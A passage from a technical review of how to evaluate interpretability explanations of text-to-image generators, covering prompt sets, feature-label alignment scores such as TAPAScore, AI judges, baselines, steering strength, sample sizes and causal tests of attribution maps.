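- **Requested:** "a wooden table". This shows whether the explanation applies in the ordinary case.
- **Left open:** "a table". The text is identical for every image, so only something that follows the picture can tell the wooden tables from the others.
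- **Contradicted:** "a metal table". If the generator draws wood anyway, the picture shows the concept against the text. If it obeys, the image is a counterexample that still contains a table.

Parts of this design are already in use. Yamamoto and colleagues ask about details the prompt leaves open, and Xu and colleagues' 1,000 editing cases include both open and contradicting prompts. The closest precedent for all three conditions is *IMPLICIT-Bench*. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it to study social stereotypes, but its design would suit any attribute. For each of 1,831 scenes, they wrote one prompt that leaves an attribute open, one that requests the attribute the generator tends to add, and one that requests the opposite. They generated three images from each prompt with Qwen-Image.

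In scenes where all three images for the open prompt showed the default attribute, requests for that attribute succeeded 97% of the time, while requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time and produced the default in 31% of images. In scenes where none of the three open images showed the default, both requests succeeded about 38% of the time. Dai and colleagues kept only scenes that seemed to have a default, 1,831 out of 4,705, so these rates don't describe prompts in general. Scenes with strong defaults are still the ones to look for when testing an explanation.

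More capable generators do not necessarily avoid the problem. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested generators on prompts that contradict how the world works and found that strong ones such as Qwen-Image often scored below weaker ones. The paper attributes this to "prior lock-in", in which associations learned in training override the prompt.

Dai and colleagues also found two practical difficulties. First, some prompts meant to leave the attribute open hinted at it. Four language models, shown these prompts one at a time, classified only 74% to 89% of them as neutral. Second, the two models that judged the images disagreed about how often the default appeared. One found it in 52.5% of the open-prompt images and the other in 37.0%. They chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of images, and mostly disagreed over whether to answer "neither". A judge therefore needs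 a "can't tell" option, and researchers should decide beforehand how to handle the images that receive that answer.

Prompts can also contradict a concept by negating it. *NegT2IBench* (2026) includes prompts like "a non-wooden bench", which still require a bench. These prompts are useful because they contain the word "wooden" but ask for something that isn't, so a feature that merely responds to the word will be active on the wrong images. Generators also often draw the negated concept. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) introduces T2I-NSI, a benchmark that pairs prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with positive versions. Depending on the generator, the unwanted concept appeared under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs, and the negation only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. Most of the remaining pairs showed the concept too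 weakly to classify.

### Testing features against human labels

Klotz and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to check sparse autoencoder (SAE) features against human concepts. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the vectors that two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, compute for whole photographs. They did not study image generators.

They began by matching features to the human labels. A feature counts as "on" for a photograph if its activation is above zero. The match between a feature and a label is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of photographs with the feature on that have the label) and recall $R$ (the share of photographs with the label that have the feature on):

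$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One concept may be spread over several features, so the procedure can match up to three features to each label. Suppose ten photographs show a striped breast, and feature A is active for six of them and for no other photographs. The procedure picks A, sets those six aside and looks for the feature that best fits the remaining four. It stops early if another feature would not improve the combined F1 score. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each feature with a version of the F1 score that gives precision more weight, because the other features can make up for low recall.

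A feature may match a label only because of other things that appear in the same photographs. For the COCO label "sports ball", the four images that most activated one matched feature were all tennis scenes, but only two clearly contained a ball. To test whether features respond to the concept itself, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one respect. For synCUB, an image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird, pose and background the same. For synCOCO, the model removed one kind of object from a scene. The researchers did not add objects, because a car inserted into a random scene, for example, would often look absurd.

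The editor often failed, and only 2,534 of the 9,000 synCOCO pairs were kept. Manual reviewers rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs were kept. People reviewed only the synCUB pairs that the check had flagged, and a later blind review of a sample suggested that about 10% of the unflagged pairs were also faulty.

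The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures how the matched features respond to the edits. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and let $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is on before and after the edit, and 0 otherwise. For one pair,

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i\in I_{\text{add}}} z_i$$

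The maximum means that the concept counts as detected if any of its features is on. So $\delta_{\text{add}}$ is 1 if the edit switches the detection on, −1 if it switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. The same calculation for the attribute that the edit removes gives $\delta_{\text{rem}}$. Averaging each over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

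Suppose the plain breasts of ten birds become striped. The "striped" features switch on for six birds, off for one and stay the same for three, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = (6-1)/10 = 0.5$. The "plain" features switch off for four birds and stay the same for six, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.4$. The TAPAScore is $0.5 - (-0.4) = 0.9$, out of a possible 2. For synCOCO, which only removes objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero and the maximum score is 1.

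The score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Some established measures failed this basic check, including one that rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that could match a label by chance. Even an untrained SAE matches labels better as its dictionary grows, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtract that baseline from their matching scores. On synCOCO, three of the four SAE types also lost alignment at the largest sizes.

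This tendency has exceptions. The declines were milder with DINOv2, and one SAE type had its best synCUB scores at the largest sizes. The training sets were also small. For two SAE types, reconstruction of unseen bird photographs got worse as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Scores might peak at larger sizes if the dictionaries were trained on many more images, as they could be for a generator.

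The edits also changed the detection of attributes they were not meant to change, in about 21% of cases on synCUB and about 12% on synCOCO. The 21% rate is a lot of noise for images that should differ in only one attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Some of the noise may come from faulty edits.

### Adapting the test to a generator

An image encoder produces one vector for a finished picture, whereas a generator produces thousands at different layers, positions and steps, all influenced by the prompt. The following adaptation is a proposal.

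Researchers would take edited pairs, such as a wooden table and the same table in metal, and add identical noise to both images. They would run the generator's network once on each, as Kim and colleagues did with single photographs, and record the features inside the table's outline. They would need to replace the rule that a feature is on if its activation exceeds zero, because with hundreds of positions, many features will be active somewhere in almost any picture. A better rule would require activity over, say, a fifth of the outlined area. The researchers should also report how many features are in use, because a dictionary may use only a small fraction of the features it contains. One of Xu and colleagues' dictionaries reproduced 99.97% of the variance in its activations while using 1.5% of its features.

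They would then compute the TAPAScore three times, giving both images of a pair the prompt "a table", then "a wooden table", then "a metal table". Features that follow the picture should score well with all three prompts. Features that follow the text would be active for both images under "a wooden table" and inactive for both under "a metal table", so the edit would change nothing and the score would be zero. The test works only at low noise, because heavy noise hides the material and leaves the prompt as the only clue to it. The test also uses states that the generator might never reach by itself, so it can supplement tests on generated images but not replace them.

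### A prompt set for "wooden table"

The following example of a small prompt set is also a proposal. Before anyone generates an image, the concept needs a rule for which pictures count. For example, a picture counts if it contains a table whose top looks like wood, whatever the legs are made of. The rule uses "looks like" because no judge can tell solid oak from a printed surface in a picture. The judge answers "What is the table top made of?", a question that doesn't mention wood.

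Each scene gets eight prompts, which differ as little as possible:

| Prompt | Role | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| "a wooden table on a beach" | requested | the feature misses wooden tables |
| "a table on a beach" | left open | the feature needs the word "wooden" |
| "a metal table on a beach" | contradicted | the feature stands for any table |
| "a table on a beach, not made of wood" | negated | the feature responds to the word "wood" |
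| "a brown metal table on a beach" | near miss | the feature stands for brown |
| "a wooden table on a beach, bleached almost white" | requested, unusual colour | the feature needs brown as well as wood |
| "a wooden chair on a beach" | near miss | the feature stands for wood in general |
| "a metal table and a wooden chair on a beach" | near miss | the feature ignores which object is wooden |

With ten scenes and four random seeds for each prompt, this makes 320 images. Using several seeds matters most for the open prompt, because it shows how often the generator produces a wooden table by default. If the table is wooden in all four images of "a table in a library", that prompt provides no counterexamples, and a hospital canteen might be a better scene. All eight prompts for a scene should use the same four seeds. This keeps the images somewhat alike, though Xu and colleagues' results show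 that they will be far from identical.

Automatic prompt rewriting has to be off, because many systems expand a short prompt into a detailed one before generating, and the added details would fill in what the open prompt leaves out. Kamath and colleagues give their rewriting model three examples to imitate, and in two of them the rewritten prompt places the objects on a wooden floor that isn't in the original.

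Before looking at any results, the researchers should divide the prompts into a discovery set and a test set. They use the discovery set to find features, name them and choose thresholds, and use the test set only once, at the end. Baker divided by image, so that two positions from one image were never split between the sets. That is necessary, but here all the prompts for one scene should also stay in the same set, because the same scene with a different seed or material is nearly a repeat. For instance, six scenes could be used for discovery and four for testing. The test scenes should also have new seeds.

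*UniEvo-VL* (2026), a study of training generators, also keeps its prompt sets separate, on a larger scale. It uses 50,000 prompts for training and another 800 for development, and reserves the official 800 prompts of GenEval 2 for the final evaluation. For the original GenEval, it confirms that no training prompt repeats a test prompt. A check for repeated wording would still miss a paraphrase such as "a beach with a table made of wood".

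The test set should also contain combinations that were absent from discovery, although they may have been in the generator's training data. If the discovery prompts cover wooden tables, chairs and spoons, the test prompts can include a wooden bicycle and a glass table. If a feature named "wooden table" is also active on the wooden bicycle, the name is wrong, but the feature may still be a good one for wood. Violins are especially useful because they are normally wooden. "A violin" should produce wood without the word "wooden", and "a metal violin" contradicts a strong default.

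### Existing prompt collections

Researchers can reuse prompts from existing collections. *CoBind* (2026) compares two older, widely used ones. GenEval has standardised prompts whose images a program can check object by object, while T2I-CompBench++ has more varied combinations of attributes and relations. According to *CCG Diffusion* (2026), T2I-CompBench++ divides each of its eight categories into 700 training and 300 test prompts, which could serve as discovery and test sets. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) offers much denser prompts, some with about 20 attributes for a single subject. For styles, Baker combined 20 objects with 50 styles from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark.

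| Collection | Size | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | 800 prompts | 40 objects; colours, materials and patterns; positions, including depth; three actions; counts from two to seven |
| SANEval | about 5,250 prompts | colour, shape, texture, position without depth, counts |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 8,000 prompts | colour, shape, texture, position with and without depth, other relations, counts, complex scenes |
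| NegT2IBench | 4,800 prompts | 79 objects; requested and negated objects, attributes and relations |
| T2I-NSI | 759,869 prompt pairs | 5,082 objects; negated objects, attributes, relations and combinations |
| *Easier Painting Than Thinking* | not compared here | many objects, many attributes, several kinds of relation, written text |
| Baker's prompts | 1,000 prompts | 20 objects in 50 styles |

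The main thing missing from these collections is prompts for the open condition, which leave the attribute out. Such prompts are of little use for testing whether generators follow instructions, which is the collections' purpose. They are easy to add to GenEval 2 because its prompts come from templates. Deleting "wooden" from a prompt gives the open version, and replacing it with "metal" gives the contradicting one.

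It is better to start with prompts that have few elements. Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen-Image got everything right in 58% of images for prompts with three elements and in 2% for prompts with ten. With the longer prompts, it would be hard to tell whether the explanation or the image was wrong.

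## Choosing scores, baselines and sample sizes

An edit meant to add glasses to a portrait can fail because no glasses appear or because the face also changes. Detecting both failures requires at least two scores, and each score needs a baseline. An explanation that lets researchers add glasses 60% of the time has little value for editing if adding "with glasses" to the prompt works 95% of the time and changes no more of the picture.

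### What the common scores measure

CLIP and SigLIP each pair an image encoder with a text encoder. Their training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together. The similarity between an image $I$ and a text $q$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $v_I$ and $v_q$:

$$S(I,q)=\frac{v_I\cdot v_q}{\lVert v_I\rVert\,\lVert v_q\rVert}$$

The text used to compute the similarity score has to name the concept under test, which the original prompt often doesn't. Even then, the score can fail to distinguish between different failures, such as a missing object and a colour on the wrong object (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026, *Imag-Eval*). Raw scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. When Xu and colleagues added the wanted attribute to the prompt and regenerated the image, the SigLIP similarity of the target region rose by only about 0.04 on average. A gain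 of 0.02 on the same measure would be about half of what changing the prompt achieved.

LPIPS measures how much two images differ by passing both through an image-recognition network and adding up the differences between their activations at each position. If a tree moves slightly to the left, the distance rises even if no viewer would mind. DreamSim compares one vector per image, using encoders tuned on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. It therefore depends more on layout and content. Neither distance separates wanted changes from unwanted ones, so Xu and colleagues average LPIPS only over the area outside the target object and a 12-pixel margin around it.

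Question-answering judges check whether an image contains particular things. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of right answers. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability of "yes". Kamath and colleagues propose Soft-TIFA, which uses one question for each element of the prompt and averages the probabilities of the right answers. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43, so the geometric mean penalises a single miss more heavily. On GenEval 2, a random correct image outscored a random incorrect one 94.5% of the time using Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

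The original *GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector only to find the objects. It uses CLIP to identify their colours and calculates their relative positions, such as left or right, from their bounding boxes. Because these rules are rigid, a correctly drawn suitcase under a table may fail if the two boxes overlap too much, as Kamath and colleagues note.

### Benchmarks that have lost their value

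When GenEval came out, its results matched human judgments on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight generators, with three people judging each image. GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest generators. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. Papers often report improvements of two or three points on this benchmark, so an error of nearly 18 points could easily hide a real improvement or create a false one. There is also little room left for improvement, since people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct when the prompts were expanded.

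An audit in *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts, also suggests that GenEval rejects correct images. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect and judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only these rejected images, so it doesn't measure how many bad images GenEval passes, and GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes.

Newer kinds of judge also become less reliable as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself, but less well on images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people fell less. *DynEval* (2026) describes other weaknesses. For example, EvalMuse, a scorer trained on 40,000 human ratings, has trouble with negation and counting, so it would be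 a poor choice for prompts like "a table, not made of wood".

A comparison between two methods could still be valid despite a judge's errors if the errors were equally common on both methods' images. They may not be, because strong steering could make one method's images drift far from anything in the judge's training data, and the judge would then be least accurate on those images.

### Checking the judge against people

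Judges can agree closely with people on average but poorly on some criteria. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), scores from Gemini 3 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human scores on 500 prompt-image pairs, although agreement was weaker for text inside images. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) compared a judge with people on 48 criteria. Agreement was above 80% on 44% of the criteria, and below 50%, no better than chance, on 10%.

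Damage to objects seems especially hard to judge. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque asked whether everything in a picture was complete and coherent, with no extra arms or floating furniture, and their automatic judge rarely agreed with people more than 70% of the time. This is a problem for steering experiments, because an intervention that is too strong may cause this kind of damage.

Researchers should therefore check the judge on the concept they are studying, using images from their own experiment. *DefaultShift* (2026), which examines how speeding up a generator changes what it tends to produce, is a good example. Three people labelled each of 300 images. For colour, 87% of the images had clear answers, and the judge's label was right for 91.2% of those. Counting the unclear cases as mistakes lowers the accuracy to 79.3%. The paper also compares the judge's accuracy on the original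 generator (93.3%) with its accuracy on two faster versions (89.5% and 90.7%). These differences could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a gap of 12 points between the original and the first faster version.

Annotators should not know which method made each image. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque acknowledge that their annotators could see the generator's name in the file names.

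A second AI judge can't replace people, because two AI judges can make the same mistakes. They may also disagree with each other. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.58 to 0.63 between GPT-4o and Gemini on 46 pairs of images. But a second judge helps identify conclusions that depend on the first. When *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4, the same three image generators ranked highest, but three others changed rank. Kamath and colleagues recommend judges with open weights, since companies can alter or withdraw closed ones.

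Even a fairly good judge makes real differences between methods look smaller. Suppose it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. A method with a true success rate of 60% would score $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=58\%$, and one with a true rate of 40% would score 42%. The measured gap would be 16 points, although the true gap is 20.

### Baselines

The table lists the baselines that researchers should compare an explanation with when they claim it is useful, and what to conclude if a baseline does as well as the explanation.

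| Baseline | What the researcher does | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | asks for the change in words, or has a language model expand the prompt | users can get the result by typing |
| Ordinary image editor | gives an editing model the finished image and an instruction | nobody needs the generator's internals for this edit |
| Vision-language model | shows a model the output images and asks what is wrong with them | the images alone reveal the problem |
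| Dense activation difference | steers with the average difference between activations with and without the concept | splitting activations into sparse features gained nothing here |
| Raw neurons | uses the best individual neurons in place of learned features | training the dictionary was unnecessary |
| Random features | repeats the procedure with random features that are active about as often | the choice of features did not matter |
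| Random weights | applies the method to an untrained copy of the network | the score does not depend on what the generator learned |

Not every task needs all seven baselines. An editing method has to outperform the image editor, while a method for finding hidden biases has to outperform the vision-language model. Both tasks need the random-feature baseline, because any large enough change to the activations changes the picture, and some of those changes will look like successes.

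Prompt rewriting can be a strong baseline. Expanding the prompts raised the share of FLUX.1-dev's GenEval images that people judged correct from 73.1% to 95.3%. On the harder GenEval 2, the share rose from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev, but by barely a percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Researchers have to turn rewriting off while testing what a feature responds to, but the baseline should use it.

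The dense difference is simple to compute. If $\bar h^+$ is the average activation over examples with the concept and $\bar h^-$ the average over examples without it, then

$$w=\bar h^+-\bar h^-,\qquad h'=h+\alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. This requires examples of the concept, which a dictionary of already labelled features does not. Xu and colleagues build their version from an image generated with the target prompt and call it an oracle, since their own method never has access to that image. A sparse feature that comes close to such an oracle may still be worth having.

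### SAEBench: proxy scores

Researchers who study language models ran into these problems first. Papers on SAEs had mostly compared reconstruction error at a given sparsity, assuming that better reconstruction meant better features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *SAEBench*, which applies eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs. The Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight measures, although its reconstruction was slightly worse at a given sparsity. Several designs that their inventors had promoted for better reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the other measures.

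SAEs can suffer from absorption, where a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "colour" feature might not respond to red things because there is a "red" feature. In the first release, a simple older type of SAE had unusually little absorption, but after Karvonen and colleagues improved its training, it had the most. They believe that many of its features in the first release were dead, meaning they were never active.

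Karvonen and colleagues also ran the random-weights check on the language model Pythia-1B. SAEs trained on the real model generally scored much higher than SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy. The exception was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which measures whether removing a concept's features harms a classifier for that concept more than it harms classifiers for other concepts. They caution that the classifiers were much less accurate on the random model to begin with, which makes TPP scores hard to compare between the two models.

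Comparing a trained image generator with an untrained one can test only some claims. It can't test claims about editing, because an untrained generator can't draw an image to edit. But researchers can run the untrained generator on lightly noised photographs and see whether its features still match labels such as "red". Some may, because the input already contains colour and a random network can preserve it. If the features match as well as those in the trained generator, the match is not evidence that the trained generator learned the concept.

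Chanin (2026), who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single runs must differ by about $3.9s$ before the difference is reliable. For TPP with 50 features removed, that threshold was 0.083, and the average score was only 0.094. For the most stable measure, a set of small classifiers called sae-probes, the threshold was 0.008 on a score of 0.800.

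When 500 features were removed, TPP scores also got worse as SAEs trained for longer. So did scores on spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting, say, gender features makes a biased classifier of professions fairer. Taken literally, both results would imply that training damages an SAE. Chanin also built artificial activations from known components, so the correct dictionary was known. On these, when many features were removed, SAEs that scored higher on spurious correlation removal tended to have lower true quality.

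A small improvement in a score can come from the random seed used in training. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and on several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 image-generator dictionaries once, so small differences between their training recipes could also come from the seed.

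### AxBench: simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, using 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma language models. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into incoherent text.

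Prompting was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive and did worse than the dense activation difference at both steering and detecting concepts in text. Dense differences were among the best methods for detection. The detection test included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench used badly labelled SAE features. They matched features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, but still trailed prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours SAEs, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting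 also did better on them. Still, the result shows that a weak score for SAEs may reflect poor labels as well as poor features.

Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because the models were trained to follow instructions. Text-to-image generators were also trained to follow prompts, but this doesn't matter to a user choosing between methods. An explanation is more likely to improve on prompting where prompts often fail, as with the strong defaults that Dai and colleagues studied. It may also help when the rest of the picture must stay the same.

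### Equal change budgets

Most steering methods can add a concept more often if they also damage more of the image. A change budget makes the comparison fairer by setting the same limit on unwanted change for every method.

SAEBench does something similar when it tests whether SAEs can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a language model. Karvonen and colleagues try many settings, discard those that push accuracy on unrelated questions below 99%, and report the best removal among the rest. The model originally answered all of these unrelated questions correctly, so the limit allows accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point.

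For images, the limit could be an LPIPS distance of 0.10 outside the target object. Suppose method A succeeds in 80% of cases at full strength with a distance of 0.30, and method B succeeds in 65% with a distance of 0.10. If weakening A until it meets the limit lowers its success rate to 50%, B is better for anyone who needs to keep the background. The limit should apply to each image, and any image over it should count as a failure. If the limit applied only to the average, a method could meet it while ruining a fifth of the images, as long as it left the rest untouched.

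Xu and colleagues report target gain and change outside the object separately, so readers can see the trade-off, but they choose the strength by target gain alone. In one of their examples, doubling the strength produced no further gain and nearly doubled the change outside the object.

The budget for unwanted changes also needs to suit the edit. Opening a closed umbrella must change pixels outside its original outline, so a strict limit there would penalize a correct edit. A limit on background changes also won't catch a red mug that changes shape as it turns blue, but a judge can check whether it is still the same object. Researchers can report success at several budgets, since users differ in how much change they will accept.

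### Choosing the steering strength

Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for each case and random seed, and reported the highest SigLIP gain as "best-of-sweep". This measures what a user could get by generating ten pictures and keeping the one with the highest SigLIP score, which is more favourable than the result of using the method once.

Counting an image as a success if it passes the judge at any of ten strengths can greatly inflate a method's score. Suppose a useless method has a 10% chance of passing at each strength, independently of the others. Its chance of passing at least once is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. In practice, images generated at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the inflation would be smaller, but not zero. Testing a random feature at the same ten strengths would measure it.

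Xu and colleagues tested their dense difference at the same ten strengths, so that comparison is fairly even, but they tried the rewritten prompt only once. They also used the same model, SigLIP 2, to find the features, choose the strength and grade the results, so a different judge should do the grading.

The remedy is to choose the strength on some images and measure success on others. Wu, Arora and colleagues split the ten instructions for each concept in half, chose the strength on one half and scored it on the other. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature by cross-validation, which repeats such a split many times and averages the results.

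A researcher might choose the strength for "wooden" using seeds 1 to 4 on the discovery scenes, fix it, and then use seeds 5 to 8 on the test scenes. The new seeds test whether the strength worked only because of particular starting noise, and the new scenes test whether it suits other pictures. Every method should get the same number of tries during development, including several wordings for the prompt baseline.

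Choosing settings by their test scores matters less when the scores have little noise. Leng and colleagues report each ImageNet model at the guidance scale with the best FID, but each FID is computed from 50,000 images, so luck can improve the reported scores only slightly.

### How many cases

Suppose one method truly succeeds in 60% of cases and another in 40%. A common standard is a test at the 5% level, which finds a difference between two equal methods only 5% of the time, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The number of independent cases per method is then approximately

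$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.24)}{0.2^2}\approx 94.1$$

which rounds up to 95 cases per method. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 30 cases per method, the test would detect this large difference about a third of the time. Telling 55% from 45% takes about 390 cases per method. The imperfect judge described above, which turns 60% and 40% into 58% and 42%, raises the requirement from 95 to 150.

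Running both methods on the same prompts and starting noise can reduce the number of cases needed, because only the cases where the methods disagree help show which is better. If one method alone succeeds in 25% of cases and the other alone in 5%, 50 to 60 shared cases are enough.

The formula assumes independent cases, and many seeds of one prompt are not independent. If a generator always draws a wooden violin when asked for a metal one, a hundred seeds show the same failure a hundred times. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two seeds of the same prompt. Then $m$ seeds for each of $k$ prompts are worth about

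$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With $\rho=0.5$, ten prompts with ten seeds each are worth about 18 cases, not 100. No number of seeds could raise ten prompts above 20. With four seeds per prompt, reaching 95 takes about 60 prompts, or 240 images for each method. The ten "wooden table" scenes from the previous section can expose a feature's mistakes, but they are too few for comparing two methods.

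For a fixed number of images, adding prompts is usually better than adding seeds. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque list their use of a single seed as a limitation, but one seed on many prompts still gives a reasonable average. Extra seeds mainly reduce the noise on the prompts already in the set. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that using four images per prompt instead of one cut the standard error of a FLUX.2 klein model's benchmark score from 2.4 points to 1.2. That standard error includes only the variation between seeds, not how much the score would change with a different list of prompts.

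What counts as a case also depends on the claim. Each scene is a case when testing whether a feature controls wood, but each material is a case when testing whether a method finds features that control materials. A thousand pictures of wooden tables would then count as one case. Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 cases but only 100 concepts, and its reported error ranges come from three seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another 100 concepts. Resampling whole concepts, with all their scenes and seeds, would give a range that reflects this variation.

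## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

To test the claim that one block of a generator holds the colour of a door, researchers can check whether a probe can predict the colour from the block's activations. They can also test the claim causally, by changing those activations and checking whether the door changes colour as predicted.

The two tests can give different results. A block may carry a trace of the word "red" that no later layer uses, so the colour is readable but changing the trace does nothing to the image. Disabling a layer that only keeps the picture coherent may ruin the door, even though the door's colour can't be read from that layer. A claim about what produces the image therefore needs a causal test, because a reading test only supports claims about what information is available.

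### Word-to-region maps

Tang, Pandey and colleagues (2022) introduced DAAM heat maps in *What the DAAM* to find out what each word in a prompt influences. That is a causal question, but they tested whether the maps matched the locations of the named objects. They generated 150 images from ordinary COCO captions and 150 from captions with the nouns swapped around, then outlined the named objects by hand. The maps' average precision, a segmentation score out of 100, was 45.4 on the first set and 51.5 on the second, compared with 15.0 and 17.2 for marking a random half of each image. They had also tried perturbing the input, but set this aside because the resulting pictures were very different.

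A comparison in the DAAM paper shows why a mask score can't establish cause. For the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels, QueryInst, an ordinary segmentation model, scored 79.4 on the first set, and DAAM scored 53.7. QueryInst's only input is the finished picture, so its higher score can't mean that it explains the generator better than DAAM does.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) makes maps for words that need not be in the prompt. It adds a token for each word, such as "dragon" or "sky", to FLUX. The added tokens receive information from the image positions but send none to them or to the prompt, so the picture stays the same. Each word's map shows how similar the attention layers' output at each image position is to their output for that word's token.

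ConceptAttention tested its maps on 4,276 real photographs with added noise. The score was mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the mask divided by the total area they cover. ConceptAttention scored 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's raw attention maps. This is good evidence that the activations reveal where things are. But the added "sky" token can't have caused the sky to appear, because the model doesn't use that token to produce the picture.

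Most of those photographs show one main object, which makes localisation easier. For *AnchorDiff*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) collected 1,272 generated and real images, each containing two or three similar-looking things, such as a lion, a tiger and a leopard. They measured how much of a word's map fell on the wrong animals. All figures in the table are percentages, and the overlap for look-alikes ignores the background.

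| Method | Generator | Overlap, ImageNet photographs | Overlap, look-alikes | Share of map on wrong objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 72.1 | 27.1 | 44.1 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 70.0 | 24.5 | 50.7 |
| ConceptAttention | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 72.0 | 40.0 | 26.4 |
| AnchorDiff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.3 | 68.9 | 12.2 |

DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2 and ConceptAttention are tied on the ImageNet photographs but 13 points apart on the look-alikes. DAAM with SDXL barely distinguishes a lion from a tiger, because the share of weight it puts on the wrong objects is close to the figure for a map spread evenly over equally large objects, which is about 55%.

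AnchorDiff finds the image position that the word's token attends to most, then spreads outwards to positions with similar attention patterns. The starting position was inside the right object in 90% of cases. The spreading step depends only on the image positions, so the sharper outline it produces shows how the network groups parts of the picture and adds no evidence about what the word did.

### Building the explanation into the network

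Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, tried to make the attribution true by construction. They replaced the layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net with ones that have no constant terms, so that the output is approximately a sum with one contribution per prompt token:

$$R(x)=\sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, and $W_i(x)$ is the weight matrix the network applies to it for this prompt. A token's relevance is the absolute value of its total contribution over all pixels and colour channels, divided by the sum of these absolute values for all tokens. If three tokens contribute 6, 3 and −1, their relevances are 60%, 30% and 10%.

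The sum is only approximate because the noisy image and the step number also enter the network and act like constants. Bernold and colleagues checked how much this matters for one picture of a penguin in a green hat. After rescaling, the contributions added up to nearly the actual picture, with a mean squared error of 0.0045. In another example, the picture lacked the shark described in the prompt, and the word "shark" had a relevance of 0.18%.

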